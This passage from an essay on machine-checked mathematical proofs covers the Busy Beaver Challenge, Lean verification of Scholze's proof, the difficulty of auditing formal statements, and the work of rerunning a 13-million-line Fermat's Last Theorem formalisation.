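Amateurs have already contributed in this way. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration with many members who weren't professional mathematicians, showed that a certain kind of very simple computer with five internal states, if it ever stops, does so within 47,176,870 steps, and that one such computer runs for exactly that long. A contributor known only by the username mxdys wrote the machine-checked proof in the proof assistant now called Rocq.

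Contributors don't have to understand the whole argument. The mathematician Peter Scholze had small lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. Lean FRO (2026) reports that they verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. People who couldn't have refereed the paper in the usual way helped settle Scholze's doubts.

The capacity argument is about auditing statements, so it doesn't contradict these examples, which are about proofs. When everyone works on one fixed statement, a single audit of that statement covers every proof submitted. Capacity becomes a problem when each new proof comes with its own new statement and definitions, as most of OpenAI's August results did. The critique of the Connes result also came from strangers. Their Lean files had no gaps, but other people still had to work out what the files meant.

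Rerunning the check can also be difficult. Anthropic says that when it formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. That line should be easy to audit, but the proof took 13 million lines of code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at it, he first isolated the code from the rest of his computer in case it did something harmful, such as deleting his files. He then tried to compile it, but his computer quickly ran out of memory. He succeeded only after Anthropic temporarily gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
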